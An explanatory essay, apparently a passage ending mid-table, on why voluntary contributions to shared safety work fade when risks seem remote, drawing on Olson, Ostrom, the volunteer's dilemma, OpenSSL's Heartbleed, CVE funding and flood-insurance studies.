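# Sustaining voluntary contributions to shared safety work when the risk seems remote

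## What shared safety work is, and when leaving it is a mistake

Shared safety work reduces a danger that people or organisations have in common, and protects everyone exposed to it, including those who did none of the work. It includes testing, incident reporting and common infrastructure. A laboratory that finds a dangerous fault in a type of equipment and publishes the result protects everyone who uses that equipment. An airline that reports a near-collision between two of its aircraft gives other airlines a chance to change their procedures before anyone dies. A flood barrier or a network of warning sirens covers a whole district, regardless of who paid for it.

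Much of this work is voluntary, and contributions tend to fall when the risk is remote. A remote risk here is one that contributors think is unlikely, or distant in time or place, whatever its true probability. Leaving is only sometimes a mistake, and an organiser needs a way to tell when it is.

In economics, a public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. Free riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) defined a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. Withholding it may be possible but uneconomic. A good is public only in relation to a particular group, so a database of test results can be a public good among its subscribers even if it is closed to everyone else. The idea is now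 used well beyond public finance. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether it helps with the risks of advanced AI, drawing on experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

### Why a shared interest is not enough

Olson argued that a group will not necessarily act to get something that would benefit all its members, even if the members are all rational and agree about the goal and how to reach it. Social scientists before him had commonly assumed that such a group would act.

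His argument starts from members who each weigh what a contribution costs them against what it brings them. Because the good is public, each member receives what the others provide without paying for it, and shares what he provides with all of them. He therefore bears the whole cost of his contribution but gets only a fraction of the benefit, and in a large group that fraction is tiny. The argument also depends on nobody reacting when one member withdraws. In a large group nobody has a reason to react, because the withdrawal makes no noticeable difference to anyone else's costs or benefits. Under these conditions each member does better by keeping his money, and if they all keep it, the group goes without something every member wanted.

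Olson answered two objections. The first is that a rational member would keep paying for fear that others would follow him if he left. Olson replied that firms in a competitive market would all gain from a higher price, yet each keeps increasing its output because no single firm's output visibly moves the price. The second is that loyalty or ideology will keep members contributing. Olson replied that no major state in modern history had managed to support itself through voluntary dues, even though states can draw on patriotism, a common culture and an obvious need for law and order.

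The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes failures in which some members produce the good while others ride free from those in which nobody produces it at all. An organiser can easily confuse the two. A collapsed scheme has no free riders, but the incentives that led members to stop contributing remain.

### Group size and selective incentives

Olson put the condition for voluntary provision in a short formula. Let V be the total gain to the group from some amount of the good, C its total cost, and F the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member will pay for the good alone if

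F > C / V

which is another way of saying that the member's own gain, F times V, exceeds the cost.

As a group grows, each member's share F usually shrinks, so any one member, or small set of members, is less likely to gain enough to cover the cost. Olson added that larger groups also cost more to organise. He distinguished three types of group. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to pay for everything. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice who contributes, and the good may or may not be provided. In a "latent" group, nobody notices who contributes, and Olson expected no one to provide the good without outside inducements.

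Inequality helps a group provide a shared good because a member with a very large stake may provide it alone, but members with small stakes then have no reason to add anything. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could explain why large countries carry so much of the burden of NATO and the United Nations.

Olson argued that an organiser needs a selective incentive to get a latent group to act. This is a reward only for those who contribute, or a penalty only for those who do not. Taxes work this way because the state punishes people who don't pay. A trade union does the same when it offers its members cheaper insurance. Workers join for the discount, and the union gains bargaining power as a by-product.

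Olson meant his theory mainly for organisations with an economic purpose. He said it could be extended to philanthropic and religious groups but was not particularly useful for studying them. It therefore fits a consortium of companies better than it fits a village's volunteer flood wardens.

### A worked example with ten organisations

Suppose ten organisations face the same possible disaster, which has probability p and would cost each of them 100 million. A contribution of 1 million to shared safety work reduces p by 2 per cent of its value, for example from 50 per cent to 49 per cent.

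The contributor's expected loss falls by 2 per cent of p times 100 million, which is p times 2 million. Paying 1 million for this is worthwhile only if p is above 50 per cent. But the other nine organisations each gain just as much. Together the ten gain p times 20 million, so the contribution is worth its cost to the group whenever p is above 5 per cent. (Olson's formula gives the same answer for the single contributor: with F at one tenth, C at 1 million and V at p times 20 million, F exceeds C / V when p exceeds one half.)

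| Probability of disaster | Contributor's gain from paying 1 million | Gain to all ten | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 1.2 million | 12 million | Self-interest is enough |
| 20 per cent | 0.4 million | 4 million | Worth doing, but needs further support |
| 2 per cent | 0.04 million | 0.4 million | The group should stop |

Above 50 per cent, an organisation will pay for the work out of self-interest. Work can also belong in this category because it is cheap or directly benefits the contributor. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by AI scientists from several countries, points to research and information that it would be in competing AI developers' own interest to share widely.

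When the probability is between 5 and 50 per cent, each member's interest conflicts with the group's. At 20 per cent, if all ten members pay 1 million each, the probability drops to about 16.3 per cent, which saves each of them roughly 3.7 million in expected losses. If one drops out while the other nine keep paying, it saves 1 million and adds only about a third of a million to its own expected loss, but the other nine lose about 3 million between them. Every member has the same incentive to drop out, and if all do, each ends up some 2.7 million worse off than if all had paid. Voluntary work in this range therefore needs something besides the members' separate interests, whether a selective incentive, an agreement, a habit of reciprocity or a law.

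Contributions can be hard to sustain even with very few participants. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that compete to develop AI and share the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk grows as the leading firm's capability moves further above a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed. A firm contributes by slowing down. In the version where risk grows in proportion to the gap, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing course alone, even when the threshold rises almost as fast as capability possibly can.

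Below 5 per cent, the group is better off if its members stop contributing. At 2 per cent, a contribution of 1 million saves the ten organisations only 0.4 million in total, so an organiser who persuades them to continue makes the group worse off.

The boundaries are less sharp than the table suggests. Each contribution reduces a probability that earlier ones have already lowered, so the tenth is worth less than the first. With a starting probability of 55 per cent, the first five contributions are worth their cost but the sixth is not, so five organisations would contribute and the other five would free-ride. The thresholds also depend on how effective the work is. If each contribution cut the probability by 4 per cent of its current value, they would fall to 25 and 2.5 per cent. The calculation also omits the cost of rebuilding a testing team after closing it, which may justify keeping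 a team for a while after the probability falls below the threshold.

Members are therefore sometimes right to stop contributing, as when the true probability drops from 10 per cent to 3. If it drops from 60 per cent to 30, their leaving is costly to the group, because the work no longer pays for any single member but each million spent still saves the group about 6 million. Contributions can also fall when the true probability has not changed, because contributors act on the probability they believe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), which treats catastrophic AI risk partly as a free-rider problem among developers, describes a hypothetical startup founder, an idealist who is convinced of having solved the problem of aligning superhuman AI with human values and dismisses the few outsiders who warn otherwise. Such a founder would believe the probability is close to zero and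 see no contribution as worth making.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

In the example so far, the ten organisations bear the whole loss. Suppose the disaster would also cost people outside the group 4,000 million. The total loss would then be 5,000 million, and a contribution of 1 million would save an expected p times 100 million. Counting everyone's losses, the work is worth continuing unless the probability of disaster falls below 1 per cent.

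If the ten consider only their own losses, they will still want to stop at 5 per cent. Between 1 and 5 per cent, stopping does serve their own interests, but outsiders carry the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure in AI development. Many of the potential harms fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

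If the group had to pay for outsiders' losses, its threshold would fall to 1 per cent. Splitting the bill equally would also raise each member's own stake from 100 million to 500 million, making it worthwhile for a single organisation to contribute at 10 per cent rather than 50. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests that collective liability for the losses left over from a catastrophe would at least make the industry's shared problem more explicit. AI companies could also lose the public's trust after an accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the paper argues that a mandate that prevented such an accident might raise their profits as well as public welfare.

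### Ostrom's challenge

The most important challenge to Olson came from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared water, forests and fisheries. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), she noted that his argument, which had become known as the "zero contribution thesis", contradicts everyday observation, since many people vote, pay their taxes honestly and give time to voluntary associations.

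Laboratory results also contradict the prediction that people will contribute nothing. In a typical experiment, each participant receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. Putting in 10 units might return 5 units to every participant, including the giver. In a group of ten, the participants would receive 50 units in total, but the giver would lose 5. Participants put in between 40 and 60 per cent of their money in the first round, even though a purely self-interested player would give nothing. Giving then declines, and over 70 per cent of participants contribute nothing in a final round announced in advance. Many people appear to give on condition that others do.

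The field evidence comes from settings with higher stakes. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) reports Wai Fung Lam's comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and some by the government. With environmental differences held constant, the farmers' systems were in better physical condition, supplied more water and grew more food. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), cites such studies as evidence against the presumption that governments always protect important resources better than users do.

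Olson's claim about size looks weaker too. Neither Lam's study, which included systems with up to 475 irrigators, nor an earlier study of 37 systems found a relationship between the number of farmers and performance. The worked example suggests why, even in theory, a larger group need not always have the same effect. If twenty organisations instead of ten share the same total loss of 1,000 million, no member would ever gain by paying alone, much as Olson expected. But if ten new organisations join and each adds 100 million of possible loss, the individual threshold stays at 50 per cent, while the group's falls to 2.5 per cent because the same work protects twice as many organisations. There are also twice as many possible contributors.

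Free riding is still a real problem. Ostrom called the temptation universal, and found that every self-organised system known to have lasted for generations spends resources on monitoring members and penalising cheats. Some groups never organise at all. But her evidence overturns the prediction that groups in the middle range must fail unless an outsider compels them.

It is less certain how far this applies to remote risks. Ostrom found that people are more likely to organise when they depend on the resource for much of their living, when they value its future benefits highly, and when cheap and reliable indicators show its condition. They tend to begin only after they have seen serious scarcity. Nepal's rice farmers need water every season, whereas members of a scheme against a disaster that has never happened may go for years without a sign that they need it. But people can create indicators.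 Ostrom's examples include herders who learn about the state of their pasture from regularly shearing their sheep, and water users who gather the data themselves.

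## Deciding how many contributors the work needs

In the example of the ten organisations, each contribution reduced the risk a little further, so the organiser wanted as many as were worth making. In much shared safety work, contributions combine differently. A sea wall protects a town only as well as its lowest section does. A software repair needs only one competent programmer, because everyone else can copy it. An organiser therefore has to know how contributions combine before deciding how many people to recruit and which of them are essential.

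### Sum, weakest-link, best-shot and threshold goods

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person provides. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities. The level of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, as with the sea wall. The level of a best-shot good depends on the largest, so one sufficient contribution provides it for everyone. Threshold goods, a further type, are provided only if total contributions reach a set level. For example, a town that has raised 11 million cannot buy a warning siren that costs 12 million.

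Suppose five organisations contribute 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 units of work. If one of them withdraws, the effect differs greatly between the four types of good.

| Type of good | All five contribute | The one giving 3 leaves | The one giving 7 leaves | What the organiser needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 12 | 8 | Many contributors |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 0 | 0 | Everyone |
| Best-shot | 7 | 7 | 3 | One reliable provider |
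| Threshold of 12 | Provided | Provided, with nothing to spare | Not provided | Enough to reach 12, and some in reserve |

The type of good also affects how tempting it is to free-ride. Hirshleifer showed that groups underprovide weakest-link goods less than goods that depend on the sum of contributions, and underprovide best-shot goods more. Someone who neglects their section of a sea wall lowers the protection for everyone, including themselves, and a neighbour's work cannot make up for it. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, so each member has a reason to wait for someone else to make it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had participants move in turn, and the results strongly confirmed these predictions.

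Hirshleifer also used the idea to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. A community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty, much as a chain depends on every link. This explanation is less encouraging for an organiser in a quiet year, when nobody's survival visibly depends on anyone else's contribution.

Weakest-link goods are vulnerable when the risk seems remote, because nobody gains from doing more than the least committed member. If one of ten landowners decides that the flood will never come and lets a section of the flood defence sink to one metre, the other nine gain no extra protection from keeping theirs at three. The organiser should spend most effort on the most doubtful member, and the other nine may find it worthwhile to pay for the repair themselves.

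Real cases often lie between these types. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) covers "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, which include Hirshleifer's two types as extreme cases. A second laboratory that checks the same equipment will usually find fewer new faults than the first did, but it may still find some.

### How testing, reporting and infrastructure fit

Shared testing is close to a best-shot good when the question is narrow. If one careful laboratory shows that a component cracks under a certain load, others need to repeat the test at most once or twice. But some faults appear only in unusual conditions that no single laboratory can reproduce, so each additional tester covers cases the others have missed. The organiser should pay one good laboratory for the narrow question and recruit many testers for the broad search. Building the laboratory is a threshold problem, because it can't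 run tests until it is complete.

Some incident reports are best-shot goods, meaning that a single good one can serve everyone. For example, after a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), one clear report that a valve sticks in cold weather may be enough for every operator to check its own valves. But this also gives each operator an excuse not to report. *Let George Do It*, a paper on volunteering, describes how a hazard goes unreported when everyone expects someone else to report it.

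Other dangers become apparent only when many reports are combined. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 flights. An airline that makes 5,000 flights a year would see it about once every two years and might put it down to bad luck. Twenty such airlines that pooled their reports would see about ten cases a year. Each report adds to the evidence, so the organiser needs many contributors, although a scheme with many members may still depend on one that sends most of the reports.

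Common infrastructure usually starts as a threshold good, because a siren network or a shared database needs a minimum amount of money before it works. Maintaining it can then depend on very few people. Software security can involve two types of task. Writing a security fix is a best-shot task, so an organiser needs one reliable programmer. But each organisation has to install the fix on its own machines, and where those machines are connected, one organisation that doesn't can expose the rest, so the organiser needs all of them to install it.

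### Why nobody may act when one volunteer is enough

Best-shot goods are not the easiest to provide, even though they need only one contributor. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) analysed a simple game that shows why.

Any one of N people can do a job that gives each of them a benefit b. Whoever does it gives up c, which is smaller than b. If nobody does it, everyone gets nothing. Each person would rather do the job than see it left undone, so Olson would have expected the group to succeed. But each would prefer that someone else did it, so acting is a person's best choice only if nobody else will act.

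Now suppose that everyone is in the same position and holds back with the same probability, q. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. A person who waits gets b unless all the other N − 1 people also hold back, which happens with probability q^(N−1). For people to be willing to do either, the two choices must be worth the same:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b, so each person holds back with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). Nobody acts if all N people hold back, and the probability of that is q^N, or

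(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

With ten people and a benefit b ten times the cost c, the probability that nobody acts is about 8 per cent. The benefit is the harm the job would prevent multiplied by the probability people assign to the danger. If the danger seems five times less likely, b falls from 10c to 2c and the probability that nobody acts rises to about 46 per cent.

| Number of people | Nobody acts when b = 10c | Nobody acts when b = 2c |
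|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 10 | 8 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 100 | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

In this model, a group that grows from ten people to a hundred becomes only slightly less likely to get the job done. A loss of belief in the danger does far more damage. If the danger is as great as before but people have stopped believing in it, each member of the group of ten loses an average of 4.6c through inaction, up from 0.8c.

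Diekmann noted that the payoffs in this equilibrium are very low. Each person can expect b − c, the same as they would get by doing the job themselves every time, so they gain nothing from having nine colleagues. Sometimes nobody acts, and at other times several people act when one would have been enough. If the ten named one person to do the job, their combined expected payoff would rise by 9c. The arrangement would also be stable, since the named person prefers b − c to nothing and the others have no reason to step in.

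The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone faces the same burden from volunteering, gets the same benefit if the job is done, and knows how large both are. It also assumes that they decide once, at the same time, without talking to each other, and that a single volunteer is certain to succeed. People in real groups can talk, and often one member has much more at stake or can do the job more easily. Some jobs also need several people. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* extends the idea to goods that require a certain number of volunteers, and argues that it describes many social problems better than the usual model.

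Experiments support only part of this account. Diekmann linked his game to "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency to feel less obliged to help when others could, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described in 1968. Later experiments have also found less volunteering in larger groups, but more overall than the equilibrium predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), participants played the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100. Volunteering did not consistently rise or fall as groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups.

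That last result is a reason not to treat the 46 per cent as a forecast. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) offers one possible explanation for the odd effect of group size. It models people who dislike not knowing the odds, and finds that a larger group can become certain to provide the good because some members always volunteer while others never do. Experimenters have also observed this pattern. An organiser with members who always volunteer would do well to find out who they are and what would happen if they left.

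### OpenSSL and the Heartbleed flaw

OpenSSL is a free software library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. It is open-source, so anyone can read, copy and change the code. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers remotely read passwords and private encryption keys. The flaw had been in OpenSSL's published code for about two years. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, cites an estimate that the flaw exposed between 24 and 55 per cent of popular websites that used this type of encryption.

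Very few people maintained the library. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* counted 11 developers, who volunteered much of their time, and one full-time employee at the foundation that handled the project's contracts. Walden writes that the project had no full-time developers. The two accounts may differ in how they count a developer who lived mainly on consulting work. The foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. The magazine ACM Queue estimated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, and the library had more than half a million lines of code.

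Many of the companies that depended on OpenSSL could easily have paid for its upkeep. They were in much the same position as Diekmann's players, except that many probably did not realise that nobody else had stepped forward. They could have seen signs of this, however. Walden reports that by the time of Heartbleed, almost 1,500 issues were waiting for an answer and the project still supported a version from 2005.

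The public sent about two hundred donations in a single week, most of them $5 or $10, totaling about $9,000. Larger sums came from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, set up within weeks. Its founding backers included Amazon Web Services, Google, Intel and Microsoft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response*. OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed* reported that nineteen companies committed almost $4 million, or roughly $200,000 each.

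The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. The team met in person for the first time. Walden found that the number of monthly code changes had tripled by the end of 2016. People reported 110 security flaws in the five years after Heartbleed, compared with 66 in the roughly sixteen years before it. Walden takes the increase as a sign of health, since a project may have few known flaws because nobody is looking for them.

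The renewed activity lasted for years. OpenSSL released a new version in 2018 and was still updating it in late 2019. How durable the money was is less clear. OpenForum Europe thought that donations to OpenSSL would soon stop without regular campaigning, and saw the pooled fund as an attempt at a more lasting source of money. In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced the initiative with a broader body, the Open Source Security Foundation, so pooled funding continued in a new form.

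Other projects had no bug like Heartbleed to draw attention to them. ACM Queue complained that money arrived only after the damage was done, and that many other projects still had no funding. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* noted, for example, that a couple of people largely maintained the software that synchronises the world's computer clocks.

### The CVE catalogue and its single sponsor

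Unlike OpenSSL, which had too little money, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme had a large budget, but it still came close to stopping. Since 1999 it has given each publicly known software flaw a standard number, so that companies, governments and researchers can tell whether they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the catalogue under contract for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). More than 530 organisations can assign numbers and publish records in their own areas, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Each organisation's records add to the total, but all of them depend on one central catalogue.

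In April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that MITRE's contract would expire on 16 April. KrebsOnSecurity published the warning in *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). MITRE told the site that existing records would stay online but that it would add no new ones. The contract was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA extended it by 11 months just before it ran out, so service was not interrupted.

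CISA disputes that this was a funding crisis. Matt Hartman, then its acting head of cybersecurity, said it was a contract administration problem that the agency had resolved in time. The distinction hardly matters to an organiser, because a delay in one office could have stopped new records from reaching the catalogue even though hundreds of contributors were ready to carry on.

The programme's funding is more secure in 2026. At the January meeting of the CVE Board (2026), members heard that there would be no gap in March, when the extension was due to end. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that CVE appeared to have moved from competing for leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. But MITRE has refused to show the contract even to the board, and board member Katie Noble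 of Intel still described funding as a large issue at a conference in late March, according to IT Brew's *The industry's beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026).

CISA was still the only federal sponsor in August. Two members of Congress had proposed writing the programme into law, but their amendment never reached a vote in the full House. A CISA official told Nextgov/FCW that legal recognition would help, though she feared that detailed rules would make the programme harder to adapt. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took on more of the work in December, when it joined CISA and MITRE at the top level of the programme, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program* reported. It will recruit, train and support European organisations that assign numbers.

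Additional contributors also create work for the centre. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) reported more than 67,000 new records by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, as researchers used AI to find flaws faster. CISA now wants to prioritise the quality of records over growth in their number.

### Rota, named provider, subscription or public funding

A rota is the easiest way to solve the volunteer's dilemma. The member on duty knows that nobody else will act, and so gains b − c by doing the job and nothing by skipping it. With ten members, each does the job one time in ten. This suits work that any member can do, such as watching an alarm or sorting incoming reports. It would have suited OpenSSL badly, because the code was so hard to understand that it put newcomers off, and a company taking a month's turn might have spent the month learning it. A rota is also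 harder to sustain when the danger seems so remote that b falls below c, because the member on duty would then rather skip the job, even if its total benefit to the group still exceeds c.

Naming a permanent provider lets someone build up skill, but it makes the group depend on them. Suppose the provider fails one time in ten. When b = 10c, that is slightly worse than the 8 per cent failure rate of ten people who each leave volunteering to chance, although it avoids having two or three people volunteer when one would do. When b = 2c, the named provider is much safer. Adding a second, equally reliable provider would cut the risk of failure to 1 per cent, but only if the two fail independently. CVE's hundreds of numbering authorities all relied on the same contract, so they did not provide this kind of backup. After the scare, the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in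 case the system faltered, which offers some protection against a short interruption.

Someone still has to pay the provider. Subscriptions spread the cost, and no single subscriber can close the service by leaving. But the service is a threshold good, which means it can run only if total contributions reach a minimum. If twenty members share a bill of $4 million and one leaves, the others must each pay about 5 per cent more. If five leave, the others must each pay a third more. The organiser should recruit more subscribers than the budget needs, or keep a reserve. Subscribers are also more likely to stay if they get something that non-payers do not. OpenSSL's foundation sold technical support and consulting, but most customers were paying for particular jobs, and little of the money went to general maintenance.

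Public funding makes most sense when the beneficiaries are too numerous to bill, as they are for CVE. Taxpayers cannot stop paying when a danger seems remote, but their government can, and it may be the only funder. When members of the CVE board set up a foundation in April 2025 to look for another way to run the programme, they cited long-standing worries about tying a global resource to a single government sponsor. If several governments paid, one late contract would do less harm. But each government could wait for the others to pay, so they would need to agree on fixed shares and on how much notice a government must give before it leaves.

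## Finding out whether people still believe in the risk

An organiser who knows how many contributors the work needs may still see them leave. Some may have stopped believing in the danger. Others may fear it as much as ever but doubt the work does any good, or find it too burdensome. These problems need different responses, but they look the same from outside because in each case the person stops contributing.

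Most of the evidence on how such beliefs change is about individuals, such as homeowners, students and paid participants in online experiments. Organisations are probably affected too. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, a paper on how to describe rare risks, notes that companies, like individuals, often fail to protect themselves against rare catastrophes.

### Flood insurance after a flood

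Ordinary home insurance in the United States does not cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it in response to a flood. Changes in sales after a flood are therefore a reasonable guide to changes in how much homeowners believe in the risk.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007. The number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8 per cent in the year of a flood, compared with the year before, and peaked the year after at 9 per cent above the pre-flood level. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. When another flood hit the same community, the number of policies rose and fell in the same way.

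The size of the jump is surprising because most of these communities had decades of flood records and public maps showing which properties were at risk, so one more flood added very little information. Sales also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. Neither the distance to the flood nor how similar the two areas' flood histories were made a difference.

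Sales may have declined partly because people moved house. They fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed close to their post-flood level in shrinking ones, perhaps because newcomers did not know about the flood. But when Gallagher compared counties with high and low migration, the difference was not statistically significant. An organiser would want to know whether long-standing members have forgotten an accident and need a reminder, or whether many members are new and may never have heard of it.

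Sales are a much poorer guide to belief when the price changes. *Homeowners drop flood insurance as FEMA rates rise* (Frank, 2025) reports that nearly a quarter of a million households had dropped their cover since premiums began rising four years earlier. The declines were particularly large in lower-income communities, according to EDF's *Study Finds FEMA’s New Flood Insurance Pricing Is Improving Risk Signals* (2025). Many of these households may fear floods as much as before.

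### Rare events and near misses

People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read about its probability, and too little when they learn about it from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared these two ways of learning. One group of participants read the possible outcomes of two options and their probabilities. The other group saw only two buttons, and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing.

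In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a one in ten chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Of those who read the probabilities, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, which is much like paying for insurance. Only 28 per cent of those who learned by sampling chose it.

Small samples explain part of the difference. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the large loss. Similarly, if a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, a member who joined five years ago has a 77 per cent chance of never having seen one.

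But later experiments found that the gap persisted even when participants saw the rare outcome as often as its probability implied. In one, participants gave the rare event too little weight in their choices, although they overestimated its probability when asked. An organiser who relies on a survey could therefore find plenty of apparent concern among members who are about to leave.

Near misses can make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including NASA staff, to assess the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In a second task, participants decided whether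 to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to drive, even though everyone was given the same probability of damage.

When an organiser reports a near miss, emphasising how close it came to causing harm seems to make people more cautious. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found this effect in later work on hurricanes. "The valve stuck, and the pressure stopped rising two minutes before the tank would have burst" is therefore a better report than "the valve stuck, but the tank held".

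### How much quiet years should change a belief

Some loss of belief is reasonable, because a year without a disaster is evidence that disasters are rare. Bayesian statistics, which sets out how new evidence should change a belief, provides a way to calculate how much. Gallagher uses a standard model in which each year either has a flood or does not, and the yearly probability never changes. A person's initial belief is a "Beta distribution" with two parameters, α and β. After t years with S disasters, the expected yearly risk is

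(S + α) / (t + α + β)

With α = 1 and β = 19, the person starts with an expected risk of 1/20, or 5 per cent. This is roughly what someone would believe if their only evidence were one disaster in twenty years. The expected risk falls to 1/25 after 5 quiet years and to 1/40 after 20. Someone with records of ten disasters in two hundred years (α = 10, β = 190) also starts at 5 per cent, but has much less reason to change their mind.

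| What happens | Starting from 1 disaster in 20 years | Starting from 10 disasters in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 quiet years | 4 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 20 quiet years | 2.5 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| 20 quiet years, then a disaster | 4.9 per cent | 5 per cent |

An organiser can judge whether a member has lost too much belief in the risk by comparing the member's estimate with what the evidence supports. If the expected risk started at 5 per cent on thin evidence, it is reasonable for a member to lower it to 3 per cent after 15 quiet years, but the evidence comes nowhere near justifying 0.1 per cent.

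Quiet years can also justify stopping contributions. Suppose the ten organisations in the earlier example face the risk and contribute every year. They start with an estimated risk of two disasters in 25 years, or 8 per cent a year. After 15 years without a disaster, the estimate falls to two in 40, or 5 per cent. The work costs the group more than it saves if the risk is any lower.

Insurance sales jumped more after a flood and faded faster than the beliefs this model predicts from the full flood record. The model fitted better when Gallagher gave older floods less weight. If each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year after it, a flood ten years ago has about a third of the weight of one this year.

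Discounting the past was a poor way to judge these floods, because the underlying risk appears to have been stable. It makes more sense when the danger is changing, which is also when the quiet-years formula fails. Suppose a port has handled dangerous cargoes for 20 years without an accident, and its expected yearly risk has fallen from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If it then doubles the number of cargoes, the risk goes back to about 5 per cent, a rise that nobody could predict from the quiet years. If it starts to handle a new explosive, its record contains no evidence about how often that explosive will cause an accident.

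### Why successful prevention leaves little proof

Quiet years are even harder to interpret when people have been working to prevent the disaster, because the organiser needs to know what would happen without that work and the record covers years when it was being done.

Suppose that safety work halves the yearly risk of a disaster, from 10 per cent to 5. Even with such a large success, a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that the work had helped. The chance of such a decade is 60 per cent with the work and 35 per cent without it. A member who initially thought it equally likely that the work had this effect or none should, after that decade, be only about 63 per cent confident that it had helped. A sceptic who says that nothing would have happened anyway could easily be right.

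Voters seem to have the same difficulty. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with their votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though the paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage. This does not prove that voters thought preparedness was useless, because people know when they have received relief, while many voters may never have heard that a bridge was strengthened.

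An organiser can make prevention more visible by reporting the faults that members found and repaired, and what each could have caused. The number of faults is not enough to judge whether the scheme works, since it may rise simply from more people looking, as with OpenSSL. A better test is to plant a harmless fault or run a drill and see whether the scheme catches the problem.

### When giving up is sensible

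In real schemes, it is hard to tell whether people leave because of what they believe about the risk or because of what they stand to gain. Experimenters can separate the two by telling everyone the probability of disaster. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues did this with groups of six students (*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, 2008).

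Each of the six players in a group started with 40 euros and could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reached 120 euros, the players kept whatever they had left. If the group fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing what they had left, depending on the version of the game, and nobody got their contributions back. Ten groups played each version.

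Each player's fair share of the target was 20 euros, which left them with 20. If nobody contributed, each player had 40 euros at risk.

| Probability of loss if the target is missed | Kept after paying a fair share of a met target | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 20 euros | 4 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
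| 10 per cent | 20 euros | 36 euros | 0 of 10 |

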